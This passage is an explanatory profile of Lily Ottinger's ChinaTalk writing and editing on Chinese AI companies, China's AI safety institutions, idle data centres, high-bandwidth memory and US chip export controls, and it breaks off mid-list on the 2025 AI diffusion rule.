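# Lily Ottinger's work at ChinaTalk on Chinese AI, chips and export controls

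## Lily Ottinger's career and her role at ChinaTalk

Lily Ottinger is an American writer and editor at ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, technology and US-China relations. She lived in Taiwan for about three and a half years, until March 2026. Since 2024 her name has appeared on ChinaTalk posts about Chinese AI companies, American limits on chip sales to China, Chinese AI safety policy and Taiwan. It has also appeared on many posts about history, from China's imperial exams to the fall of the Soviet Union. She wrote some of these posts. For others she edited a conversation or prepared an outside researcher's text, and ChinaTalk's bylines often don't distinguish this work from her own writing.

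### ChinaTalk and its readers

Jordan Schneider publishes ChinaTalk's newsletter and hosts its podcast. In *Our Year in Review* (2025), he called 2025 the outlet's eighth year and his third on it full time, and he counted more than 150 newsletter editions and a hundred podcast episodes that year. The staff is small for that output. Schneider named four analysts he had brought on: Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria. He described the job as the kind of open-ended, self-driven think-tank position he had wanted in his twenties, which suggests that the analysts are fairly free to choose their subjects. He also wrote that he lacked the money to hire more of them, partly because he accepts only funding that donors have not tied to particular work.

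ChinaTalk's Substack newsletter had 65,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, up 60% in a year. By the middle of 2026 it had passed 75,000, according to ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026). The podcast had about a million downloads in 2025, with 10,000 to 15,000 listens per episode. Schneider compares these numbers with those of the Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and Brookings, three of the largest American foreign policy think tanks, which each report around 200,000 email subscribers, built up over two decades on far larger budgets.

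It is harder to establish who these readers are. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, Schneider says they include White House staff, officials at every relevant US agency, congressional aides, company executives and more than a thousand journalists, and that half of the podcast's listeners are outside the United States. That passage is a pitch to advertisers, so it may exaggerate. The endorsements on the same page are firmer evidence of reach because they come from named people. Two are from former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and H. R. McMaster, and one is from Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Sullivan later gave the podcast an interview.

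Much of what these people read about in ChinaTalk depends on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Corvino and Zakaria estimated in 2026 that China holds the equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips used as a common yardstick), or about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools and related technology abroad, or forbid the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In April 2018, for example, BIS cut off the export privileges of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and in October 2022 the US brought in broad controls on sales of advanced computing chips and chipmaking tools to China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that several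 people at the conference, a large AI gathering in China, said tariffs had receded as a concern, leaving export controls and US blacklists of companies as the main grievance.

### From a cram school to ChinaTalk

Ottinger described how she came to this work in *Goodbye, Taiwan*, a diary that ChinaTalk posted on 11 March 2026, the week her time on the island ended. She had moved there three and a half years earlier, around autumn 2022, with a new mathematics degree and three semesters of Mandarin. Her first job was at a cram school, a private school that pupils attend on top of their ordinary classes. She taught policy debate, an American form of competitive debate in which teams argue for and against a proposed government policy. She wrote that she had no idea then that the move would lead to a job at ChinaTalk.

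Nothing in that account suggests she had earlier training in journalism, Chinese politics or semiconductors. She kept learning Mandarin by talking to people. She discussed politics with taxi drivers and strangers in bars, and picked up the words for corruption, the housing crisis and martial law. By 2026 she was working directly from Chinese ministry documents.

Ottinger was working with ChinaTalk by June 2024, and possibly some months earlier. It is unclear whether she was still teaching then. The diary gives no start date for the job, and no announcement of her hiring has surfaced. Her earliest known byline is from 3 June 2024, when ChinaTalk listed her after Schneider and Nicholas Welch, another of its editors and writers, on "Deterring a Taiwan Invasion". A second part followed two days later. ChinaTalk had advertised early that year for people to work on production and AI analysis, but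 only the timing suggests a link between Ottinger and the advertisement. Her byline became regular in the autumn, with at least five posts in the four weeks from 23 September, and by October ChinaTalk was calling her an editor.

Her current title is unclear. ChinaTalk listed her among its analysts in its review of 2025 but did not say whether she was still an editor.

Ottinger kept working for ChinaTalk after she left Taiwan. Her latest byline with a reasonably firm date is on a long article about AI in Chinese schools, published by 6 April 2026, when a blog reposted an extract under her name. ChinaTalk's mid-2026 list of ideas also links to a post she wrote after touring Chinese AI labs for ten days, but doesn't give its date. She mentions a personal Substack in the diary, but neither that newsletter nor any appearance on another organisation's programme has been found, so her known public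 record is essentially what ChinaTalk has posted.

### What she does there

The posts that carry her name fall into several kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind of post | Example | Date | Listed authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article written alone | "China's AI Education Experiment" | April 2026 | Ottinger |
| Co-written article | "Taiwan on Trump-Zelenskyy, Getting Nukes, TSMC Deal" | 5 March 2025 | Ottinger and Irene Zhang |
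| Edited interview | "Xi's Military Meltdown" | 28 January 2026 | Schneider and Ottinger |
| Guest article | "Where's China's AI Safety Institute?" | 20 November 2024 | Ottinger |
| Round-up of news or past posts | "Best of the Month" | 14 March 2025 | Ottinger |

She also co-hosted an interview in October 2024 on how Taiwan sees the contest over chips. A ChinaTalk post of 22 April 2025, listed under Schneider's name and hers, included the line "We're at ICLR!", referring to the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main annual meetings for machine-learning research. She writes travel pieces too. In 2025 she looked for Chinese connections in Kyrgyzstan, and she and Zhang wrote about a trip to Korea.

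Ottinger shares a large proportion of her ChinaTalk bylines with Schneider. In early July 2025, her name was on five of the twelve latest posts on ChinaTalk's front page. She shared four with Schneider: a quarterly check-in on the state of America, and conversations on the Wagner mercenary group, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and private donors' support for science. All four titles, or close variants, appear twice on ChinaTalk's list of its 2025 posts, probably once for the podcast episode and once for the edited text. The fifth post, which she signed alone, was a Friday round-up on hovercraft, Labubu dolls and tea.

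Ottinger did her own reporting for ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, which asks why the Communist Party wants AI in schools, which uses the Ministry of Education favours, and what stands in the way. She relies mainly on a white paper that the ministry released in May 2025 and another that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese internet company's computing arm, released a month later. She compares these with procurement records, which show, for example, that iFlytek charged one school 1,744,000 yuan (about $254,000) for its classroom software in 2022. She also interviewed Leo He, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who had done charity work in rural China, and the anthropologist Andrew Kipnis.

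She concludes that AI may do more for surveillance and publicity than for learning. She argues that new equipment pleases parents and makes officials look good, but university places remain scarce and rural schools are still short of money and teachers.

The footnotes and closing notes are as useful as the argument for judging Ottinger's methods. She checked three schools that Alibaba's white paper presents as models. She found that one is a real testbed for AI tools, though she saw no coverage outside the white paper of the detailed student profiles it describes. She thought the ministry's write-up of another looked like a publicity stunt, and she found no second source for the last. She acknowledges that she could learn little from inside rural classrooms. Every academic she interviewed complained that fieldwork there had become very hard, and the only teacher willing to talk to her worked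 at a prestigious international school. An earlier version of the article credited the ministry with Alibaba Cloud's analysis, according to a correction. The article also discloses that the reporting received a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. This seems slightly at odds with Schneider's statement that ChinaTalk takes only unrestricted money, though the grant may have gone to Ottinger and not to the outlet.

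### How to read a ChinaTalk byline

Ottinger has the sole byline on both the education article and "Where's China's AI Safety Institute?", but only the education article is her own work in the ordinary sense.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. According to the November 2024 article, China had no official one but did have several institutions doing similar work. The article opens by introducing Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest as researchers on international AI governance and China, and directs readers to their full report, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The body uses the first person, with phrases such as "our recent report" and "our report finds", so "our" must refer to Elmgren and Guest. At the end, an editor invites readers to look at "Karson and Oliver's full report".

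Anyone going by the byline would wrongly attribute the article's opinions to Ottinger. For example, Elmgren and Guest speculate near the end that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would be a natural choice to run a Chinese institute. Their suggestion is not evidence of Ottinger's view of Yao. The byline is evidence that she handled the text for ChinaTalk, and it seems fair to infer that she or Schneider thought the subject worth running in the week that the world's AI safety institutes met in San Francisco.

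Guest posts also appear under other editors' names. In his review of 2025, Schneider mentions a piece by a Japanese colonel at the Air War College in Alabama on Japan's wartime plans to defend Taiwan against an American invasion. This is almost certainly the post of 7 July 2025 that ChinaTalk lists under Nicholas Welch. But ChinaTalk doesn't always do this. Three weeks after the safety institute article, Rita Liao had her own byline on a first-person account of how her China technology beat fell apart. Readers therefore can't tell from a staff byline alone whether a guest wrote the post.

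Ottinger's byline is evidence that she worked on a post, but the claims in it may be someone else's. If the introduction names outside writers, the argument is theirs and she edited it. In an interview, each statement belongs to the person who said it. "Xi's Military Meltdown" carries her byline, but in the passage that ChinaTalk reprinted in its mid-2026 list, Schneider asks the question and Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst of China, answers that Xi Jinping's purge of his generals shows confidence about Taiwan. A round-up of other people's work shows what she chose to pass on, which is weaker evidence of what she believes.

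The claims are Ottinger's when she is the only author, no guest appears, and the text refers to her own interviews or doubts. For articles she wrote with a colleague, it is fairest to credit both unless the text marks who wrote which part, as it sometimes does when one author reports from a particular place.

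## Chinese AI companies, the state and safety policy

Ottinger was working on DeepSeek before the company became famous. On 9 December 2024 ChinaTalk posted "Deepseek: From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker", part of a series of translations about Chinese AI labs, with her as the only listed author. The hedge fund is High-Flyer, a Hangzhou firm that owns DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was cheap to build for what it could do, and it was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run them. By mid-February ChinaTalk had filed twelve posts under DeepSeek, seven of them with Ottinger's name.

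### DeepSeek and Beijing

On the day of R1's release, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang. *DeepSeek's New Burdens* (2025), posted on 6 February, is about how such government attention might affect the company. Ottinger and Schneider are the listed authors, but ChinaTalk credits the text to an anonymous contributor with the pen name Code Smith.

Code Smith expects some of the pressure on DeepSeek to be commercial. DeepSeek was short of compute, and the obvious suppliers were China's hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. OpenAI had gone to Microsoft for the same reason. Code Smith argues that this partnership turned OpenAI from a non-profit committed to open source into a for-profit company with closed models, and that DeepSeek could go the same way. Code Smith also expects DeepSeek's engineers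 to get better offers elsewhere. The phone maker Xiaomi had already hired one.

Most of the article, though, is about how state backing could help or hurt DeepSeek. If Beijing made DeepSeek a "national champion", a company it favours to represent the country, DeepSeek would find it easier to raise money. China had just set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI, and the Bank of China had announced a trillion yuan of AI financing. Local governments run a lot of China's compute and could give DeepSeek priority access. Ministries could share health or traffic data with it, or buy its products, as they had with the camera maker Hikvision. In return, officials might scrutinise Liang's hedge fund more closely, take up staff time with political study sessions, or demand a "golden share", a small stake with special voting rights. Foreign governments that already distrusted the app's handling of data would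 have another reason to ban it.

Code Smith's best evidence on whether state favour makes companies lazy comes from two books. Douglas Fuller writes in *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* that Lenovo, the computer maker, won a large national tender in 1996. State purchases rose from 21% to 31% of its sales, and it lost interest in developing technology because it could do well without it. Huawei also had growing state support from the mid-1990s, but its founder, Ren Zhengfei, politely turned down offers of more government loans, according to Eva Dou's *House of Huawei*. Fuller adds that Huawei spent 6 billion yuan on 3G equipment while the government kept delaying 3G in China. Huawei made its first loss in 2002, then sold the equipment abroad. Two companies picked for their contrast can't show how often state support makes companies lazy, but Huawei's case does show that it doesn't always do so.

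Code Smith does not fully answer whether DeepSeek needs Beijing, and calls the exercise speculative. A single meeting with a premier was weak evidence of close ties. Better evidence would be a golden share or a board seat, direct state funding, privileged access to compute or data, or large government contracts.

Liang soon appeared on state television at a symposium that Xi Jinping held for business leaders, but this is also thin evidence. The commercial prediction has held up better, as DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in 2026. Tencent was among the investors, so High-Flyer is no longer DeepSeek's only backer. But Tencent's money isn't state money, and none of Code Smith's four signs has clearly appeared.

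Beijing's AI policy is hard to forecast. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders rated the country's technology and its economy. DeepSeek restored their confidence in the technology while the economy stayed weak, so the two factors supported opposite policies for the first time in that period.

### The return of national destiny

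ChinaTalk posted Ottinger's next DeepSeek piece, *DeepSeek and Destiny*, on 4 March 2025. It listed Ottinger and "afra" as authors but labelled the article a guest piece by Afra, a freelance writer and podcaster who had worked in technology. Afra asks why so many Chinese people took an AI start-up's success as a sign of the nation's fate.

They used the word *guoyun* (国运), from the characters for "state" and "fortune". In traditional Chinese cosmology, the fortunes of the state were tied to patterns in the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. Afra knew the word mainly from costume dramas about imperial China. Then Feng Ji, creator of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement on the level of national destiny. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the internet security company Qihoo 360, described it as a member of China's "AI Avengers Team" against the United States.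 Newspapers and social media repeated the theme over the Chinese New Year holiday, when the animated film *Nezha 2* was also breaking box office records. Some people asked DeepSeek to read their horoscopes, and feng shui masters visited Liang's ancestral home.

Afra attributes the mood partly to the pandemic. Afra went two years without seeing family in China, and a cousin had a breakdown after three months confined to a university dormitory. After that, Afra argues, a story in which present hardship leads to national triumph was comforting, even therapeutic. The second explanation is an older sense of injury. Many Chinese people learn their modern history as a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, and American chip controls and investigations of Chinese scientists revive that feeling. Afra quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who thinks Chinese engineers give their code away largely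 to win respect from foreigners who assume that China only copies.

Afra's article persuasively describes how some people felt, but its evidence is posts, headlines, a popular novel and personal experience, with no polling. A reader living in China commented that they had seen little new optimism outside technology circles. Afra's timeline also complicates the idea of a revival, because Xi told the Chinese Academy of Sciences that reform "concerns national destiny" in May 2018, nearly seven years before R1. Officials already used this language, and DeepSeek seems to have given it a popular subject.

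### Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with its team in Wuhan, launched Manus on 6 March 2025 and called it the first general-purpose AI agent. An AI agent is a program that carries out the steps towards a user's goal itself, for example by opening web pages, clicking buttons and writing files. The company's founder wanted little to do with national glory. Four days after the launch, Ottinger and Schneider published ChinaTalk's *Manus: China's Latest AI Sensation*. ChinaTalk names no guest, so the analysis is theirs.

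Ottinger and Schneider ask in the subtitle whether "a wrapper" had just beaten OpenAI and Anthropic. A wrapper is a product built around somebody else's model. Its maker adds the interface, instructions and tools, and pays the model's owner to use the model. Manus's responses to prompts had indicated that it might run on Claude, Anthropic's model, and a co-founder then confirmed that it did. This was awkward for a company based in China, where they say running a product on Claude would be illegal.

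Ottinger and Schneider's evidence that Manus was better is fairly thin, and their wording is suitably careful. They write that Manus "ostensibly" beat OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a public set of test tasks for AI assistants. Users reported that it was better at rebooking flights than OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Manus was invitation-only, and sellers were reportedly listing codes for 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, though Ottinger and Schneider doubted that anyone had paid that much.

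The more original part of the article is its translated interviews with the founder, Xiao Hong. He told investors in 2023 that a perfect shell around a large model would still be "a big deal", and he turned down $30 million from ByteDance in early 2024. He targeted customers abroad because he thought that market was larger and easier, and he expected the private data from his browser add-on to set the company apart. He said he could do nothing about geopolitics except treat it "as an input". Ottinger and Schneider found him pragmatic and interested in profit, unlike the founders of DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, who mixed national pride with grand hopes for AI.

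Schneider discussed Manus with three guests in ChinaTalk's *Manus: A DeepSeek Moment?*, posted on 11 March. Ottinger shares the byline but doesn't speak. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, said his favourite test for agents was booking a train ticket on Amtrak's website. OpenAI's agent, Operator, consistently failed it, while Manus passed on the first attempt. Shawn Wang, who runs the AI engineering podcast *Latent Space*, said people in its community had compared the two agents side by side and Manus kept winning. These trials were informal, but they didn't depend on the company's own figures.

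Manus ran on an American model, but no American company had built it. ChinaTalk's subtitle for the episode uses the phrase "product overhang" for the gap between what existing models can do and the products made from them. Rohit Krishnan, an essayist, blamed the big labs' priorities. He said they wanted smarter models and expected useful products to follow, and that many of their researchers would quit if told to work on agents for a while. Start-ups held back because they expected OpenAI to outcompete them. Wang added that agent builders had done better with modest tools that assist a person than with fully autonomous ones, so scepticism had been reasonable until the models improved.

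Ball suspected that Manus also worked better because it had no guardrails. Krishnan had searched for comments by Xiao on safety and found none, which didn't trouble him much. He thought an agent that could barely book a train was an engineering problem, and that people should get it working before they restrained it. Ball was more worried about who would be liable when an agent caused harm, since the user, several model makers and a company beyond the reach of American courts might all share the blame. Wang and Ball said Manus was not a second DeepSeek moment, but Krishnan said it was one for products.

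Ball also warned that the big labs' next agents might crush Manus, and Schneider expected Chinese agents to face severe regulatory trouble in the United States. Neither foresaw where Manus's main trouble would come from, though the US Treasury did look into an investment round that the American firm Benchmark led in April 2025. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) reports that by July Manus had moved to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in Beijing and Wuhan. There is no evidence that Ottinger wrote that review. Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion.

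China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's top economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). The agency cited national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). By October Manus had raised more than $500 million.

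So the labs have not crushed Manus, at least as a business. It reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by December 2025, although its once startling demonstrations had become ordinary. The episode is also relevant to Code Smith's question about DeepSeek. Manus had moved its headquarters, cut most of its Chinese staff and served foreign customers from the start, yet the Chinese state could still cancel its sale. DeepSeek, which is famous and based in Hangzhou, would presumably find it even harder to avoid state interference.

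### Moonshot and the open models

ChinaTalk posted *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* on 19 March 2025, listing Angela Shen, Schneider, Irene Zhang, Nicholas Welch and Ottinger as authors. It is a translation, with a short introduction, of an interview that Yang Zhilin, a founder of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, gave to the Chinese outlet Overseas Unicorn in February 2024, so the opinions are Yang's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.

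Yang argued that scaling up computing power, data and the other ingredients was the only thing that had worked in seventy or eighty years of AI research. Moonshot therefore needed more compute, but it could stand out by building models that take in very long texts at once and remember a user's whole history. He wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with ByteDance's commercial sense. The interview was already a year old when ChinaTalk ran it, so its value is as a record of what a leading Chinese founder believed before R1 changed the industry.

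Observers had doubted that start-ups without a hedge fund behind them could copy DeepSeek's approach. In the view of ChinaTalk's year-end reviewer, Moonshot proved them wrong with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team followed. The reviewer counted nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 as open and expected the trend to continue, which it has. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far according to *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Code Smith had wondered whether the Party would order Chinese labs to stop releasing open models once they reached some level of ability, but it did not stop Moonshot from releasing K3.

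By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. The strongest public models were still American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese models were some months behind, partly because their developers were short of chips. Ball's judgment in March 2025 that R1 was at best level with OpenAI's o1 has therefore held up better than the talk of destiny. In the same conversation, Wang said that a company training its own model should expect the next open Chinese release to be better. That is now a fair description of the market for most companies outside the few leading American labs.

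### China's missing safety institute

Elmgren and Guest's November 2024 article, "Where's China's AI Safety Institute?", covers how China tests advanced AI for danger. They ask who in China does the work of an AI safety institute and why no single body filled that role. Ottinger and Schneider's article on Manus and Code Smith's on DeepSeek contain little about such testing.

Elmgren and Guest found the work spread over several organisations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a quasi-governmental research body, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory knew most about testing models. Either could speak with some authority to British or American officials about how to measure whether a model could help an amateur make a bioweapon. Technical Committee 260 was the clear choice for talks on standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet censor, had more power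 over AI companies than any of these, but Elmgren and Guest thought it poorly suited to dealing with foreigners.

Elmgren and Guest offer several reasons why China had not picked a single AI safety institute. Cities were competing for the role. Beijing and Shanghai had both founded local institutes, and Beijing's shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and met with its British counterpart in October 2024. Prestige may have mattered too, because China wants to lead on AI governance and the institutes were a British and American idea. China may also have worried that the United States would keep it out of the international network even if it built an institute. The cities' actions are evidence of the rivalry, but the worries about prestige and rejection are Elmgren and Guest's inferences, and they cite no official who voiced them.

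Their evidence that China was interested at all is stronger. China sent a vice minister to the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, though it declined to sign the joint statement at the next one in Seoul. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the country's best-known computer scientists, publicly called for a Chinese institute in July 2024. That summer, a major Communist Party meeting called for AI safety oversight in a passage otherwise about threats such as natural disasters. Elmgren and Guest conclude that a single body would make talks easier, because foreigners would know whom to approach, but that cooperation didn't depend on one. Kenya and Australia had no institute either and were still invited to the network's first meeting.

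They thought China might eventually combine its existing bodies into a consortium. A group of Chinese institutions soon did something close to that, launching the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. The association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a network rather than a new state laboratory. In July the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which ChinaTalk's year-end reviewer read mainly as an appeal to developing countries, with most of its items not yet carried out.

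*Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution made after a two-week trip there, argues at length against the view that China doesn't care about AI safety and will never slow down. Americans who oppose AI safety rules often make that claim.

The legal requirements for Chinese AI companies mostly concern political content. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, from March 2026, is probably by Nick Corvino and not Ottinger, since a reader's comment thanks "Nick". It describes the filing that the Cyberspace Administration requires before a company can offer a chatbot or similar service to the public. The filing includes a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The model must also handle a bank of sensitive questions, refusing some and answering ordinary ones. The requirements are largely meant to stop the model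 from calling Taiwan independent or explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The author posed as a student start-up and messaged vendors on Taobao, the shopping site, to see how a small company would comply with the filing rule. They offered to handle the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), some with a full refund if the regulator rejected the filing. More serious firms, such as RealAI, also attack models to find their weaknesses and publish research on loss of control. The rule gives all of these businesses customers, while Western safety firms rely on companies that buy their services voluntarily.

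But the author found that regulators rarely ask about biological weapons or about models that pursue goals of their own, and that officials had done little in response to leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests of such dangers. Agents may force a change, because a list of banned words does little to control a program that can make payments. The author guesses that the Cyberspace Administration will leave the technical problem to the companies and punish them when an agent does something the regulator dislikes.

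## US export controls and Chinese chipmaking

The Biden administration issued its last export controls in January 2025, and DeepSeek's success soon led people to ask whether any of the controls worked. ChinaTalk's semiconductor page lists six posts that Ottinger co-wrote with colleagues or a guest between 6 January and 22 April of that year. She hasn't taken a position on the controls under her own name in any known post.

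### Idle data centres and a chip shortage

The piece closest to her own writing is ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, posted on 4 February under the names of Nicholas Welch, Ottinger and Schneider. Reports of idle data centres in China had been appearing since early 2024, and by that September it cost less to rent Nvidia chips in the cloud in China than in the United States. The three writers find this puzzling because, if the controls had made AI chips scarce, Chinese companies should have been using every chip and paying a lot to rent more. To explain it, they combine two long Chinese articles from November 2024, one by Wu Junyu in the business magazine *Caijing* and one by Zhang Shuai for the technology site TMTPost. Most of the figures are Wu's and Zhang's.

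Wu used buyers' spending to estimate how many chips China had added in 2024. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for more than 130 billion yuan of capital spending, two state telecoms operators planned 84.5 billion, and local governments and state companies had committed at least 27.5 billion. Wu's cautious estimate was 700,000 Nvidia H20s, a weakened chip designed to stay within the American limits, and 300,000 Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had estimated more than a million H20s and 550,000 domestic chips, but Wu reports that most people in the Chinese industry didn't believe that estimate.

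According to Zhang, the new AI data centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 (a card-hour is one chip available for one hour), but customers used only 560 million, about a third.

The first explanation is that many of the chips had gone to the wrong buyers. Companies and local governments had bought them believing that anyone who owned chips would make money. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working as a single machine, which requires very fast networking, software to divide the work, and staff who can keep everything running when parts fail. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, said that some of China's "10,000-chip clusters" were really a few hundred or a few thousand chips in each of several cities. Others had all their chips in one building but split them between different models. A company could therefore find nowhere suitable to train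 a large model while chips sat idle. Huawei's chips made this worse because engineers had to adapt their software to run on them. Wu described domestic chips as usable but not yet good to use.

Zhang reports that public clouds use 40% to 60% of their capacity, while privately run computing uses at most 5%. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud had already asked several ministries to put more of the country's chips into public clouds. Both companies sell public cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

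The second explanation is that demand for training fell before demand for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, had grown enough to replace it. In 2023 so many Chinese companies were training models that one large technology firm paid up to twice Nvidia's official prices. A year later most of those companies had given up. Zhang writes that only about 10% of 188 officially approved models were still in training, though ChinaTalk's editors warn that the figure has no source. Inference was growing fast. Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day in May 2024 and a trillion a day in August. Some engineers expected the surplus to end by the middle of 2025.

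Beijing responded by refusing energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight approved hubs. Welch, Ottinger and Schneider thought this would make 2025 less chaotic. *MIT Technology Review* soon counted more than 500 data centre projects announced in 2023 and 2024, at least 150 of them finished, according to TechSpot's *China AI craze has led empty data centers*. Chinese publications were reporting that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. That figure comes third-hand from press reports and is much higher than Zhang's, but both indicate idle capacity.

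ChinaTalk's article is weakest on how much computing these chips could do. Its summary suggests that a million new chips could in theory make several 100,000-chip clusters, the size needed to compete with the next American models. But an H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's raw processing power. For training, 700,000 H20s roughly equal 105,000 H100s, enough for one such cluster, and only if they were all in one place.

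### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies wanted the H20 anyway because of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, with thousands of vertical wires running through the layers. Manufacturers place the stack right beside the processor. The additional wires and shorter path allow far more data to move each second than if the memory were elsewhere on the circuit board.

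AI chips need fast memory because they have to read a language model's parameters from memory for every token they generate. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second. It can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second for a single user, one token at a time, however fast its processor is. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, which makes it attractive for inference despite its slow processor.

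Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, control nearly all of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 the US restricted sales to China of HBM and some of the tools for making it. In *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst in Washington, estimated how soon China could make its own. ChinaTalk posted the article on 17 April 2025 under his name and Ottinger's, but the estimate is Wang's, since the article is written in his first person and relies on his own industry checks.

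Wang compares when CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, might mass-produce each generation of HBM with when the leaders did. CXMT had reportedly begun making HBM2 in the second half of 2024, and that December Wang put it six to eight years behind. By April he had heard that it would skip a generation and make HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. Hyundai Motor Securities, a brokerage in Seoul, expected CXMT to make the next version, HBM3E, in 2027, three years after the leaders. The "3-4 years" estimate comes from these two gaps. Wang's own best guess was four years, and he thought it was too early to judge HBM3E.

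The estimated gap halved in four months because of reported plans and a broker's forecast, although CXMT had not yet made either product in volume. Wang checked that the plans were plausible. The research firm TechInsights had found CXMT making DRAM about as dense as the leaders' in 2021, though on larger chips and with an unknown defect rate. Micron had also made the kind of DRAM that HBM3E needs without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, which requires machines China can't buy. But Wang acknowledges leaving out much of the stacking and bonding, which he believes will be easier for Chinese firms. He also thought CXMT's stockpile of foreign tools would last only until 2026 or 2027.

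Wang expected HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but CXMT ran into trouble and delayed it to the second half, according to Mujtaba in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The South Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that the company was on track for the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. These reports put the gap at four years or slightly more, so Wang's guess looks good and the three-year figure looks optimistic. Counting years may also understate CXMT's lag, because the leaders keep advancing. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) points out that if CXMT reached HBM4 several years late, the best AI chips would by then be far beyond it.

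CXMT is nevertheless doing well as a business. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expected its stock market listing to be the largest ever by a Chinese semiconductor company.

### What the January 2025 guests expected

Ottinger also shares the byline with Schneider on three ChinaTalk episodes about export controls from January 2025. The first, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, was posted on 6 January. In it, Schneider talked to Lennart Heim, who studies compute at the think tank RAND, and Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*. Test-time compute is the processing a model does while it answers. Heim explained that if a reasoning model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, it uses its chips for ten times as long, so a country needs many more chips to serve the same number of people.

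Heim therefore thought the controls would hurt China most when it tried to deploy AI widely. A company with fewer chips can serve fewer users, so it earns less and has less to spend on its next model. He didn't accept that DeepSeek's success showed the controls had failed. The first controls, in 2022, had a loophole that let Nvidia sell China slightly altered chips that were just as effective, and the US took a year to close it. DeepSeek had also reportedly stocked up on good chips beforehand. Heim worried more about theft, since anyone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it.

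Miller was less sure that China was short of chips. He pointed to the low rents and noted that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu hadn't raised their spending as steadily as American companies had. A month later, ChinaTalk's article on the surplus weakened that second point with Wu's figures, which show the three companies' capital spending up 121.6% in the first half of 2024, the fastest growth since 2018.

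The second episode, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, posted on 15 January, is about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had just issued. Heim explained it to Schneider, Miller and two other guests. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Everyone else could buy them within limits:

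- Orders below about 1,700 H100s' worth of processing power needed little more than a notice to BIS.
- Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 H100s.
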